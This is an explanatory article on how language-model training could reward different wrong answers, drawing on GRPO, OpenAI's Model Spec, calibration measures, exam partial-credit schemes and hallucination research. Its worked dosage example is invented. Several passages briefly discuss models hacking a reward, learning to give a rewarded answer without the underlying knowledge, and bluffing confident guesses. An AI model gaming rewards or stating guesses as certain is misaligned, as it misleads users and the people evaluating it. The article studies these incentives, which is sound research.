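# Ranking wrong answers in the training of language models

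## What a right-or-wrong grade leaves out

A large language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities computed from the text so far. Developers first fit those probabilities to an enormous body of writing. Later they usually train the model with rewards too. The model answers questions, a grader scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For questions with checkable answers, such as maths or programming problems, the usual score is a binary reward, which is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for anything else.

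A binary reward gives all failures the same score. A near miss, a large error, and a wrong answer that came with a warning that it might be wrong all earn 0, and "I don't know" usually does too. Ranking wrong answers replaces that single score with different rewards for different failures, or with comparisons that place one failure above another.

The order of wrong answers matters more when the model fails more often. If the model can't find the right answer to a problem, that order is the only information the reward could provide. It makes little difference when the model can find the right answer, because any sensible reward ranks that answer first.

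### How training by reward works

For checkable questions, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers the same question several times, and its replies differ because it picks words partly by chance. A checker then marks each reply, comparing the final answer with the known one for maths and running tests for code. The algorithm compares the marks and changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its probabilities) to make the better replies more likely and the worse ones less likely.

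Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the workhorse of this kind of training. Its central quantity is the advantage of a reply, which in its simplest form is a subtraction:

advantage = reward of the reply − mean reward of all replies to the same question

Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative. The advantage depends on how the reply's reward compares with those of the other attempts in its group, so a reply with a reward of 0 can become more or less likely. If all the replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question produces no update.

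Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, uses the subtraction alone. GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread. The division changes how much each question counts relative to the others. Within a group, it does not change the sign of any advantage or the order of the replies, so the subtraction is enough for comparing failures.

### Five replies to one question

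Suppose a user asks for the dose of a medicine and the correct dose is 50 mg. (The example is invented, and so is the medicine.) The model gives five replies:

- A: "50 mg, certain"
- B: "55 mg, certain"
- C: "500 mg, certain"
- D: "500 mg, but I doubt it"
- E: "I don't know"

A binary reward gives the five replies 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.2, so reply A has an advantage of +0.8 and each of the others has −0.2. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, 0.4, which makes the advantages +2 and −0.5.

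Bay and Yearick prove an exact formula for the resulting update. It uses each reply's direction, meaning the change in the parameters that would raise that reply's probability fastest. For binary rewards, and leaving aside some stabilising terms, the GRPO update on one question is the average direction of the right replies minus the average direction of the wrong ones, all multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. In this example, the update is 0.4 × (direction of A − average direction of B, C, D and E). The wrong replies enter only through their average, so "I don't know" gets the same weight, a quarter, as a confidently stated tenfold overdose.

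If the model later produces one of these failures more often than another, the reason is what it already tended to write or what it learned from other questions, not the grade on this one. A binary reward doesn't distinguish between right answers either, so "50 mg, but I doubt it" would also have earned 1.

So a trainer might want to rank the failures. But in what order?

The obvious way to rank wrong answers is by their distance from the correct one. Reply B is off by 5 mg and replies C and D by 450 mg, so B ranks above both. Reply E names no dose, so it has no such distance, and the trainer has to decide where to rank it.

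Ranking by confidence reverses part of this order. B and C both present a wrong number as certain. D also presents a wrong number but includes a warning not to rely on it, so D ranks above B, even though D's number is ninety times further from the truth than B's.

Ranking the answers by harm gives yet another order. C is clearly the worst, since a reader who trusts it takes ten times the correct dose and has no reason to check. D gives the same number but also gives the reader a reason to check it. B is probably harmless for most medicines, but possibly not for one with a narrow safety margin. E may well be the best of the four because it sends the reader to a pharmacist or the leaflet in the box, though it may not be if the patient needs the medicine now and there is nobody to ask.

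All three orderings are reasonable, but they can't all be the training signal at once. To show what difference the choice makes, each column of this table assigns rewards that follow one of the orderings. The rewards, like the dose, are invented. The number in brackets is the advantage, calculated without GRPO's extra division.

| Reply | Right or wrong | By distance | By confidence | By harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
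| A: "50 mg, certain" | 1 (+0.80) | 1 (+0.62) | 1 (+1.30) | 1 (+1.16) |
| B: "55 mg, certain" | 0 (−0.20) | 0.9 (+0.52) | −1 (−0.70) | −0.2 (−0.04) |
| C: "500 mg, certain" | 0 (−0.20) | 0 (−0.38) | −1 (−0.70) | −1 (−0.84) |
| D: "500 mg, but I doubt it" | 0 (−0.20) | 0 (−0.38) | −0.5 (−0.20) | −0.6 (−0.44) |
| E: "I don't know" | 0 (−0.20) | 0 (−0.38) | 0 (+0.30) | 0 (+0.16) |

Training on the scores in the distance column raises the probability of "55 mg, certain" almost as strongly as that of the correct reply. Training on the confidence column raises the probability of "I don't know" and lowers the probabilities of "55 mg, certain" and "500 mg, certain" equally strongly. A ranking can therefore make some failures more likely, as well as penalizing some less than others.

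This effect depends on the other replies in the group. If the model gives reply A four times and reply B once, the mean reward in the distance column is 0.98, and B's advantage falls to −0.08. Training therefore makes the near-miss more likely while right answers are scarce and less likely once they are common, which is roughly what a trainer would hope for. But on questions where right answers stay scarce, the model can settle on the near-miss.

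Choosing which ranking to use is therefore a separate decision from choosing to rank, and arguably the harder one. A binary checker needs only the correct answer, 50. The trainer needs a measure of distance to rank by distance, a way to detect hedges to rank by confidence, and an estimate of what a reader would do next to rank by harm. Each addition also gives the model another way to hack the reward, which means earning it in a way the designer did not intend.

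### The order that OpenAI published

In May 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the part on expressing uncertainty, OpenAI ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

For the five replies, this gives the order A, E, D, with B and C tied for last. The ranking depends on confidence and ignores how far each answer is from the correct dose, so the tentative 500 mg ranks above the confident 55 mg, even though 500 mg would be the worse error for a patient.

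The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) keeps the five steps word for word, alongside considerations about harm. Under this edition, how explicitly a model should express doubt depends on both how unsure it is and how much a wrong answer could harm the user, from embarrassment to serious physical injury. OpenAI also lists incorrect medication dosages among its examples of errors in execution. The stakes determine how much caution a reply needs, but they do not reorder the five steps, and B and C still tie.

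The worked examples in the same edition are more revealing than the ranking, because they don't always follow it. OpenAI labels sample replies as compliant, as having minor issues, or as violations. In one example that does follow the ranking, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a 32-character fingerprint that software computes from a text and that nobody can work out by intuition. A reply that admits uncertainty and recommends a tool is compliant. A wrong hash is a violation even with "I believe" in front of it, and OpenAI marks it as worse without the qualifier.

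In another example, about a hard competition math problem, OpenAI counts a flawed solution in which the model flags its own doubtful assumption as having only minor issues, but counts the bare reply "This question is too hard for me" as a violation. This ranks a hedged wrong answer above no answer, the reverse of the published order. Giving up after several visible attempts is also a minor issue, so OpenAI treats at least two kinds of "no answer" differently.

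OpenAI's reason for the second violation is that the reply conflicts with the chain of command, its rules on whose instructions a model follows. The user asked for an attempt and got none. The two cases probably also differ in how useful a wrong answer can be. A flawed proof can contain steps that someone can use or repair, but a hash with one wrong character is no more useful than a random string. If so, no single ranking of failures will suit every kind of question, and a general ranking can only be a default.

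OpenAI has since updated the document, according to its *Model Release Notes*, in December 2025, mostly about teenage users, and in August 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". It made a larger change on October 29, 2026, reorganising the text around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. One of these is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The same article reports that the revision removes much of the detailed style guidance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and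 don't help with the difficult cases.

Choosing between an answer of 500 mg given with doubt and one of 55 mg given with certainty is one of those difficult cases, and honesty is too broad a value to settle it. The five-step order is safest to cite as OpenAI's position in the 2024 and 2025 editions.

The Model Spec's five-step ranking also sets out how a model should behave and doesn't cover how to train it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as an interface that leaves out the exact training recipe. It acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and it lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own techniques. A binary reward can easily produce such a conflict, because it reduces the five steps to two by scoring both kinds of right answer 1 and everything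 else 0.

A trainer who adopts all five steps must still decide how large the gaps between them are, because the ranking gives only their order. Suppose a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a model has an 80% chance of being right. If a confident error scores −1, answering confidently scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the model should answer. If a confident error scores −10, the average is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the model should not answer, even though the outcomes are ranked in the same order.

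### Calibration

To check whether a model uses phrases like "certain" and "I doubt it" well, researchers ask for its stated confidence, written c, which is the probability it gives that its answer is correct. (Under the October 2025 Spec, models should avoid such percentages in ordinary conversation unless somebody asks for them.) A model is calibrated when c matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct.

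Calibration is a property of many answers. Reply C alone doesn't show whether the model is calibrated, because even a calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

The standard measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

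expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, so its accuracy is 75% and the gap is 0.15. It gives 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 22 right, so its accuracy is 55% and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the questions, or 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in both groups, by an average of 11 percentage points.

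A model can get a low error without helping its users tell good answers from bad ones. The model in the example answered 67 of the 100 questions correctly. If it had stated 67% confidence in every answer, all its answers would have landed in a single bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, and its error would have been 0. Like the Spec's ranking, the measure also doesn't account for how far off a wrong answer is or how much harm it could do, so "55 mg" and "500 mg" at the same stated confidence count as the same miss.

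A binary reward does not depend on c, so a model that writes "certain" after every answer earns exactly what it would earn by marking its doubts accurately. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, summarise earlier research as showing that models' confidence corresponds poorly to their performance. They attribute this partly to training and evaluation that reward an answer every time, whether or not the model knows it. They also report that further training can improve the match substantially, but their own experiments on ten models suggest that it may not give a model a general ability to detect its confident errors, which in the dosage example are replies B and C.

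## How exams give credit for partial knowledge

Examiners have worked on a version of this problem since at least the 1950s. In a multiple-choice exam marked right or wrong, a student who narrowed the question to two options and picked the wrong one gets the same zero as a student who had no idea, and a lucky guesser gets the same mark as someone who knew the answer. Examiners use the term "partial knowledge" for anything between knowing the answer and having no idea, and they have invented many ways to give marks for it.

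The methods are easiest to compare on a single question. Suppose an exam asks for the dose of the invented medicine and offers four options: 5 mg, 50 mg, 100 mg and 500 mg. The right answer is still 50 mg. One student knows that 500 mg is far too much, but thinks the other three are equally likely.

### The same student under different marking schemes

Number-right scoring is a binary reward: it gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A student who can rule out one of four options earns 1/3 of a mark on average by guessing among the other three, and 0 by leaving the question blank. Guessing is always better than leaving a blank, since even a student who knows nothing earns 1/4 of a mark on average.

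Formula scoring takes marks away for errors. With R right answers, W wrong answers and k options per question:

score = R − W/(k − 1)

With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a mark. A blind guess now earns 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 marks on average, the same as a blank. But the student who has ruled out 500 mg can expect 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of a mark, so guessing is still slightly better than leaving a blank. Guessing is also risky, since the student either gains a mark or loses a third of one.

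Elimination testing, which Coombs, Milholland and Womer introduced in 1956, lets students earn partial credit without guessing. Students strike out the options they believe are wrong. They gain one point for each wrong option they strike out and lose k − 1 points, here 3, if they strike out the right one. By striking out 500 mg, the student earns one of the three available points, or 1/3 of a mark. Striking out another option at random would have a 2/3 chance of gaining 1 point and a 1/3 chance of losing 3, an average loss of 1/3 of a point, so the student should stop there.

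Jennings and Bush (2006), in *A Comparison of Conventional and Liberal (Free-Choice) Multiple-Choice Tests*, worked through the algebra for an equivalent test in which students tick every option that might be right. On a four-option question, a student who can rule out one option is certain to score 1/3, the same as the average from guessing among the other three under number-right scoring. A student who can rule out two options scores 2/3, compared with an average of 1/2 from guessing under number-right scoring.

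Not every examiner welcomes this generosity. Average marks rise compared with formula scoring, so the examiner has to set harder questions or move the pass mark, as Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*. They tested a rule by Arnold and Arnold that avoids the inflation. A student who strikes out x wrong options and keeps the right one earns

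x / ((k − x)(k − 1))

and a student who strikes out the right one loses 1/(k − 1), whatever else they struck out. For the student who has ruled out only 500 mg, the mark is 1/(3 × 3) = 1/9. This equals the average value of the guess under formula scoring, but the student gets it for certain.

In answer-until-correct testing, students keep choosing until they find the right option. Slepkov (2013) describes a scratch-card version in *Integrated Testlets and the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique*, in which scratching the correct box reveals a star. In his four-option physics exam, a right answer earned 1 mark on the first attempt, 0.3 on the second and nothing after that. The student in the example would average 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.43. Because every student leaves a question knowing its answer, the next question can build on it without punishing the same mistake twice.

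Bruno de Finetti proposed the most informative method in 1965. Students write down a probability for every option, here 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and the mark depends on the probability they gave to the right one. If the mark simply equalled that probability, a student who leans 70 to 30 towards one of two options would average 0.58 by reporting that honestly and 0.70 by claiming certainty. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, therefore used a logarithmic rule, 1 + log₁₀(probability), cut off at the low end, under which students get the best average by reporting their probabilities honestly. They also tried a simpler method, in which students rank the options and the mark depends on how high they placed the right one.

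In confidence-based marking, the student picks one answer and one of three confidence levels. University College London introduced the scheme in 1994, according to its designer (Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence-Based Marking*). A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks depending on the level, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. If the answer has probability p of being right, the three levels earn p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6 marks on average. Level 1 is therefore best when p is below 2/3, level 2 when p is between 2/3 and 0.8, and level 3 when p is above 0.8. A student who finds three options equally likely has p = 1/3 and should choose level 1.

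This table puts the methods on one scale, where full marks for the question equal 1. The last column is for a different student, who is certain that the answer is 500 mg.

| Method | Knows nothing | Has ruled out 500 mg | Certain of 500 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-right | 0.25 on average | 0.33 on average | 0 |
| Formula scoring | 0 | 0.11 on average | −0.33 |
| Elimination, 1956 rule | 0 | 0.33 for certain | −0.33 |
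| Elimination, Arnold and Arnold's rule | 0 | 0.11 for certain | −0.33 |
| Answer-until-correct | 0.33 on average | 0.43 on average | 0.3 at most |
| Probabilities, logarithmic rule | 0.40 for certain | 0.52 for certain | lowest possible mark |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.08 on average | 0.11 on average | −2 |

### Which wrong answer loses the most

All of these methods score a firm false belief below ignorance. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (Frary, 1980) analysed six scoring methods and showed that this must be true of average marks. The methods differ in which false belief they penalise most. Some penalise all false beliefs equally. One penalises a student most for believing in a specific wrong option, while two others penalise a student most for being sure only that the right option is wrong.

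The 1956 elimination rule can produce odd-looking results. A student who is certain of 500 mg strikes out the other three options, earning 2 points for the two wrong ones and losing 3 for the correct one, 50 mg, for a total of −1. A student who strikes out only 50 mg, and has no view on the rest, scores −3. The student who is confident in a tenfold overdose therefore gets the better mark. Jennings and Bush concede that one could argue for the reverse, and OpenAI's five-step order ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident one.

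The rule makes more sense as a way to measure knowledge. The first student correctly rejected two wrong options and the second rejected none, so the first arguably knows more. But anyone deciding how a person or a model should behave would care much more about what happens to the patient.

As with OpenAI's five steps, the sizes of the differences between marks matter as well as their order. Gardner-Medwin discusses a scheme used elsewhere that kept the rewards of 1, 2 and 3 but set the penalties at 1, 2 and 3. It still penalizes the most confident error most, but the average marks for the three levels are now 2p − 1, 2(2p − 1) and 3(2p − 1). Level 3 is therefore the best choice whenever p is above 1/2, and a blank is best whenever p is below 1/2. Students never gain by using levels 1 and 2, and those who use them honestly score lower on average than those who bluff.

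He also labels the levels with numbers because words like "certain" and "unsure" mean different things to different people. A trainer who wants to reward the hedge in "500 mg, but I doubt it" would have to decide how much doubt it expresses.

### What a wrong option says about ability

The schemes so far fix the marks in advance. Statisticians have a different approach, called item response theory, which estimates a student's ability from the whole pattern of answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a student of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with this probability:

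P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This model treats all wrong answers alike. Darrell Bock's nominal model, from 1972, does not. It gives each option j a slope a_j and an intercept c_j, and estimates both from the answers of many students:

P(option j) = e^(a_j θ + c_j) / (sum of the same term over all options)

The slopes determine whether a student's choice of wrong option gives information about ability. Dividing the probability of 100 mg by that of 500 mg gives e^((a₁₀₀ − a₅₀₀)θ + c₁₀₀ − c₅₀₀). If the two slopes are equal, θ drops out and the ratio is the same for strong and weak students, so knowing which of the two errors a student made adds nothing to knowing that the student was wrong. If the slopes are 0.5 and −0.5, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of choosing 100 mg over 500 mg by e, or about 2.7, so a student who picked 100 mg is probably stronger than one who picked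 500 mg.

The other two standard models need the examiner to rank the answers first. Fumiko Samejima's graded model (1969) estimates, for each grade of answer, the ability at which a student has an even chance of reaching that grade or a better one. Geoff Masters's partial credit model (1982) compares neighbouring grades and estimates the ability at which a student is equally likely to get either. Both can show how hard each step is. Only Bock's model can estimate the order from the data, by ranking the options by slope.

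Elimination testing suits the partial credit model because the number of wrong options struck out gives a natural set of grades. *Modeling partial knowledge on multiple-choice items using elimination testing* (2019) derives the model for such answers, applies it to an engineering exam, and reports that the extra information gives more accurate estimates of ability. An earlier comparison, *Measures of partial knowledge and unexpected responses in multiple-choice tests* (2007), found that partial scoring reduced the number of answers that did not fit the model's expectations. It also found that partial and conventional scoring do not measure the same knowledge, which makes it harder to claim that one is just a more precise version of the other.

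### How much more reliable the marks become

Examiners judge a marking scheme mainly by its reliability, meaning how far differences in marks reflect stable differences between students rather than luck. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is usually higher for longer tests.

Poizner and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment, because they controlled what their students knew. They wrote questions on subjects such as the construction of Kentucky rifles and gave 507 psychology students fact sheets that ruled out between one and four of the five options. A third of the students answered in the usual way, a third ranked the options, and a third assigned probabilities. A 25-question right-or-wrong test would have needed 13 more questions to match the reliability of ranking and 16 more to match that of assigning probabilities.

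Used perfectly, the probability method would have had a reliability of 1.0, against 0.73 for ranking. In practice the two did about equally well, and only after the researchers excluded two of the 169 students, who had evidently misunderstood the four-page instructions or refused to cooperate. In a follow-up with 63 students and a vocabulary test, both methods again did better than right-or-wrong scoring, and the probability method did best, though each estimate was based on only 20 to 23 people. Poizner and colleagues recommended ranking for most occasions because students learn it quickly.

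Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, compared confidence-based marks with the number of correct answers on 17 real medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. Reliability was 0.924 with confidence-based marks and 0.887 with the number of correct answers. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, achieving the same gain by lengthening the exam would take about 55% more questions, which is close to what Poizner and colleagues found for a different method.

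A scheme could become more reliable by consistently measuring the wrong thing, such as how self-assured a student is. Gardner-Medwin checked for this by splitting each exam into odd and even questions. Confidence-based marks on one half predicted the number of correct answers on the other half slightly better (a correlation of 0.829) than the number of correct answers on the first half did (0.814). So at least some of the gain in reliability reflects knowledge. However, his students had practised extensively, and he adjusted marks upwards for those whose confidence was badly matched to their accuracy. The gain might be smaller without the practice or the adjustment.

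The figures for answer-until-correct are more modest. In Slepkov's two physics exams, taken by about 50 students each, the average correlation between a question's mark and the total rose from 0.39 to 0.41 when second attempts counted. Slepkov and Godfrey (2019), in *Partial Credit in Answer-Until-Correct Multiple-Choice Tests Deployed in a Classroom Setting*, then analysed 26 university exams and found that partial credit raised both this correlation and overall reliability. Students who got more questions right first time were also more likely to earn partial credit when their first answer was wrong, which suggests that second attempts were not just guesses.

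*A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997) compared seven methods by six criteria, using different groups of examinees and tests in four content areas. The best method depended on the content. Stronger examinees were better judges of what they knew, so they had more to gain from methods that relied on that judgment.

A change of marking scheme can greatly affect individual students even when the average changes little. Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie (2025), in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, marked the same answers under both schemes in ten exams at a medical school in Tehran. The average was 13.1 out of 20 under number-right scoring and 12.3 under certainty-based marking, but 85 of the 794 passes under number-right scoring became fails, and 34 of the 141 fails became passes.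 Without a separate test of competence, nobody can tell which scheme's results were more accurate.

### Marks for boldness

Under formula scoring, two students with the same knowledge can get different marks because one is more willing to guess. For the student choosing among three doses, a guess has a 1/3 chance of gaining 1 mark and a 2/3 chance of losing 1/3 of a mark. If losing a mark feels more than one and a half times as bad as gaining one feels good, the student leaves the question blank, even though guessing would gain 1/9 of a mark on average.

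De Laet, Vanderoost and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing engineering students with multiple-choice exams*, included this kind of loss aversion in a simulation. Arnold and Arnold's elimination rule reduced its effect on marks when students would express doubt, because they no longer had to choose between guessing and leaving the question blank.

It is less clear whether the effect does much damage in practice. Many studies look at gender, on the theory that women take fewer risks in exams. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave people practice questions from a US college admissions test in history. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one. The two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence, and differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half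 of the gap.

But Funk and Perrone (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, found that women did better than men in an exam taken by more than 500 economics students in Spain. They randomly varied which questions carried penalties, and women's lead was larger on the penalised questions. Risk aversion changed how students answered but not their overall scores. Leite-Mendes, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, found no link between Portuguese medical students' attitudes to risk and the number of questions they left blank. They also note that the SAT, the main US admissions test, dropped formula scoring in 2016.

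Students express doubt when the exam lets them. Vanderoost and colleagues compared formula scoring with Arnold and Arnold's elimination rule in real exams taken by 683 medical students. Each student took one course's exam under each method. Under elimination, more than 95% marked doubt on at least one question, and the share of blank answers was about 5 percentage points lower than under formula scoring. Average marks did not differ after adjusting for students' ability. In De Laet and colleagues' survey of 134 engineering students, 78% preferred elimination to formula scoring, even though 61% said it took longer.

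Students could still be overconfident when the exam let them show partial knowledge. In the two engineering exams that De Laet and colleagues analysed, more than four in five of the responses that ruled out the correct answer left only one wrong answer standing. Some of these were presumably guesses and others sincere mistakes, but the answer sheets don't show which.

Researchers also disagree about whether confidence contaminates test scores at all. Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026), in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy*, argue that knowing how sure to be is part of intelligence and that tests should measure it. They quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who complained in 1971 that ordinary tests encourage "the vice of acting and speaking as though we were certain". Harrison and colleagues paid people to solve pattern puzzles. Some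 had to choose one of eight answers, while others could spread 80 tokens across all eight and earn up to $2 a puzzle, as Petrova (2026) describes in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*. Women did much better with tokens than when they had to pick one answer, and overtook the men.

The result depends on counting appropriate doubt as part of performance. Someone who wants to know only whether a person can solve the puzzle would score doubt separately.

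### From students to models

Incentives affect models in almost the same way as they affect exam takers. If guessing has a higher average reward than abstaining, training will tend to produce guesses, and a scheme like the one with penalties of 1, 2 and 3 will tend to produce bluffing. As in exams, a grader can credit partial knowledge only if the answer format reveals it. For example, the answer "55 mg, certain" doesn't show which other doses the model considered.

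Some of the exam's difficulties mostly disappear when training a model. The model doesn't need to understand four pages of instructions, because training adjusts it according to the rewards. Risk aversion also matters less, since GRPO doesn't inherently penalize gambles that increase the average reward.

This also changes which exam rule is better. Arnold and Arnold's rule gives a student in doubt the same mark that a guess would earn on average. A nervous student prefers the certain mark, but training on average reward favours neither the certain mark nor the guess. The 1956 rule gives 1/3 for honest elimination and only 1/9 on average for going on to guess, so it favours honesty. It also inflates marks, which is a drawback for examiners but hardly matters in training that subtracts the average.

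Formula scoring works poorly for language models because its penalty, 1/(k − 1), depends on the number of options, k, and most questions put to a model have no listed options. If a thousand answers are conceivable, the penalty is only 1/999 of a mark, which is close to number-right scoring. An error penalty for models therefore needs a justification other than cancelling out blind guesses.

The most important difference is that an exam is mainly meant to measure an ability that doesn't change while the student takes it, whereas a reward changes the model being tested. A lucky guess in an exam adds a little noise that averages out over a hundred questions, but in training the update makes that guess more likely next time. Exam scoring can also be meant to change students' behavior. Gardner-Medwin introduced his scheme partly to change how students study, and Slepkov chose a credit of 0.3 for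 a second attempt partly to keep them thinking. But students take only a few exams a year, while a model's parameters change with every batch of graded replies.

This matters most for the statistical models. Suppose Bock's model shows that strong students who get the dose wrong tend to pick 100 mg, and a trainer gives that answer partial credit. The answer indicated ability among students who had no incentive to choose it. Once the trainer rewards it, a weak language model can learn to write "100 mg" without learning anything the strong students knew, and the answer no longer indicates ability.

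## Rewards for saying "I don't know"

The smallest useful change to a binary reward is to stop treating "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns this much on average:

p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when that average is above 0, which happens when

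p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers give confidence thresholds t of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With no penalty, t is 0, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right.

Formula scoring in exams is a special case. Its penalty of 1/(k − 1) gives a threshold of 1/k, the success rate of a blind guess among k options. If the questions have no listed options, a trainer can choose how confident the model should be before it answers, t, and set the penalty L to t/(1 − t). For example, requiring 99% confidence for answers about doses means setting a penalty of 99.

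Some researchers fix the penalty at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining, a. The same reasoning then gives a threshold of t = (1 + a)/2, so setting a to 0.5 has the same effect as raising L to 3.

This table shows the scores of the five replies to the dosage question at three penalties. As before, the number in brackets is the advantage without GRPO's extra division.

| Reply | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
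|---|---|---|---|
| A: "50 mg, certain" | 1 (+0.80) | 1 (+1.40) | 1 (+2.60) |
| B: "55 mg, certain" | 0 (−0.20) | −1 (−0.60) | −3 (−1.40) |
| C: "500 mg, certain" | 0 (−0.20) | −1 (−0.60) | −3 (−1.40) |
| D: "500 mg, but I doubt it" | 0 (−0.20) | −1 (−0.60) | −3 (−1.40) |
| E: "I don't know" | 0 (−0.20) | 0 (+0.40) | 0 (+1.60) |

Replies B, C and D still tie at every penalty. Separating them would require penalties that differ by type of error. Only the position of E has changed, and training now makes that reply more likely.

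E abstains and earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean reward is negative, which is exactly when the success rate among the attempted answers is below t. In the example, one attempt in four is right, which is below both 0.5 and 0.75. The group of attempts provides an estimate of p, so nobody has to ask the model how sure it is. On a new question, though, the model gets only one try, so training helps only if the model has learned some internal sign of which questions it tends to get wrong.

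### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. The model is first fitted to text, which teaches it patterns, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could correct this, but developers choose methods and models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks count only right answers.

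Such scores always favour guessing over abstaining. An abstention earns 0. One of the possible answers is right, so whatever the model believes, at least one has some chance of being right, and giving it earns more than 0 on average. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even its grading scale may put "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

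Ranking models by accuracy alone can distort a comparison, as it does for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but if a right answer earns one point, a penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer reverses the order. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from abstaining more often.

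Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do. To test whether open rubrics would change a developer's incentives, they tried a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows average SimpleQA scores without and with this check.

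| Model | Accuracy, penalty not stated | Score at L = 1, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. With the penalty stated, the check helped all four, and it also helped them at L = 3 and L = 9. Without the check, every model scored below zero at those two penalties, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher.

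The check also raised scores slightly at L = 0, by 0.01 or 0.02, but with a different technique. Abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. They also concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A benchmark with open rubrics measures whether a model can follow a stated threshold, but a developer would still have to choose one for ordinary conversation.

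### Training with three rewards

Changing the training reward is more direct than changing the benchmark. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, so L = 1. It trained two mid-sized open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, and trained the same models with a binary reward for comparison.

When Llama could consult retrieved documents, it answered 48.8% of questions right and 43.5% wrong before this training. Binary training raised the share of right answers to 60.3%, left 39.5% wrong, and almost eliminated abstention. With the three-valued reward, Llama got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and abstained on 24.0%. That is about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than with binary training.

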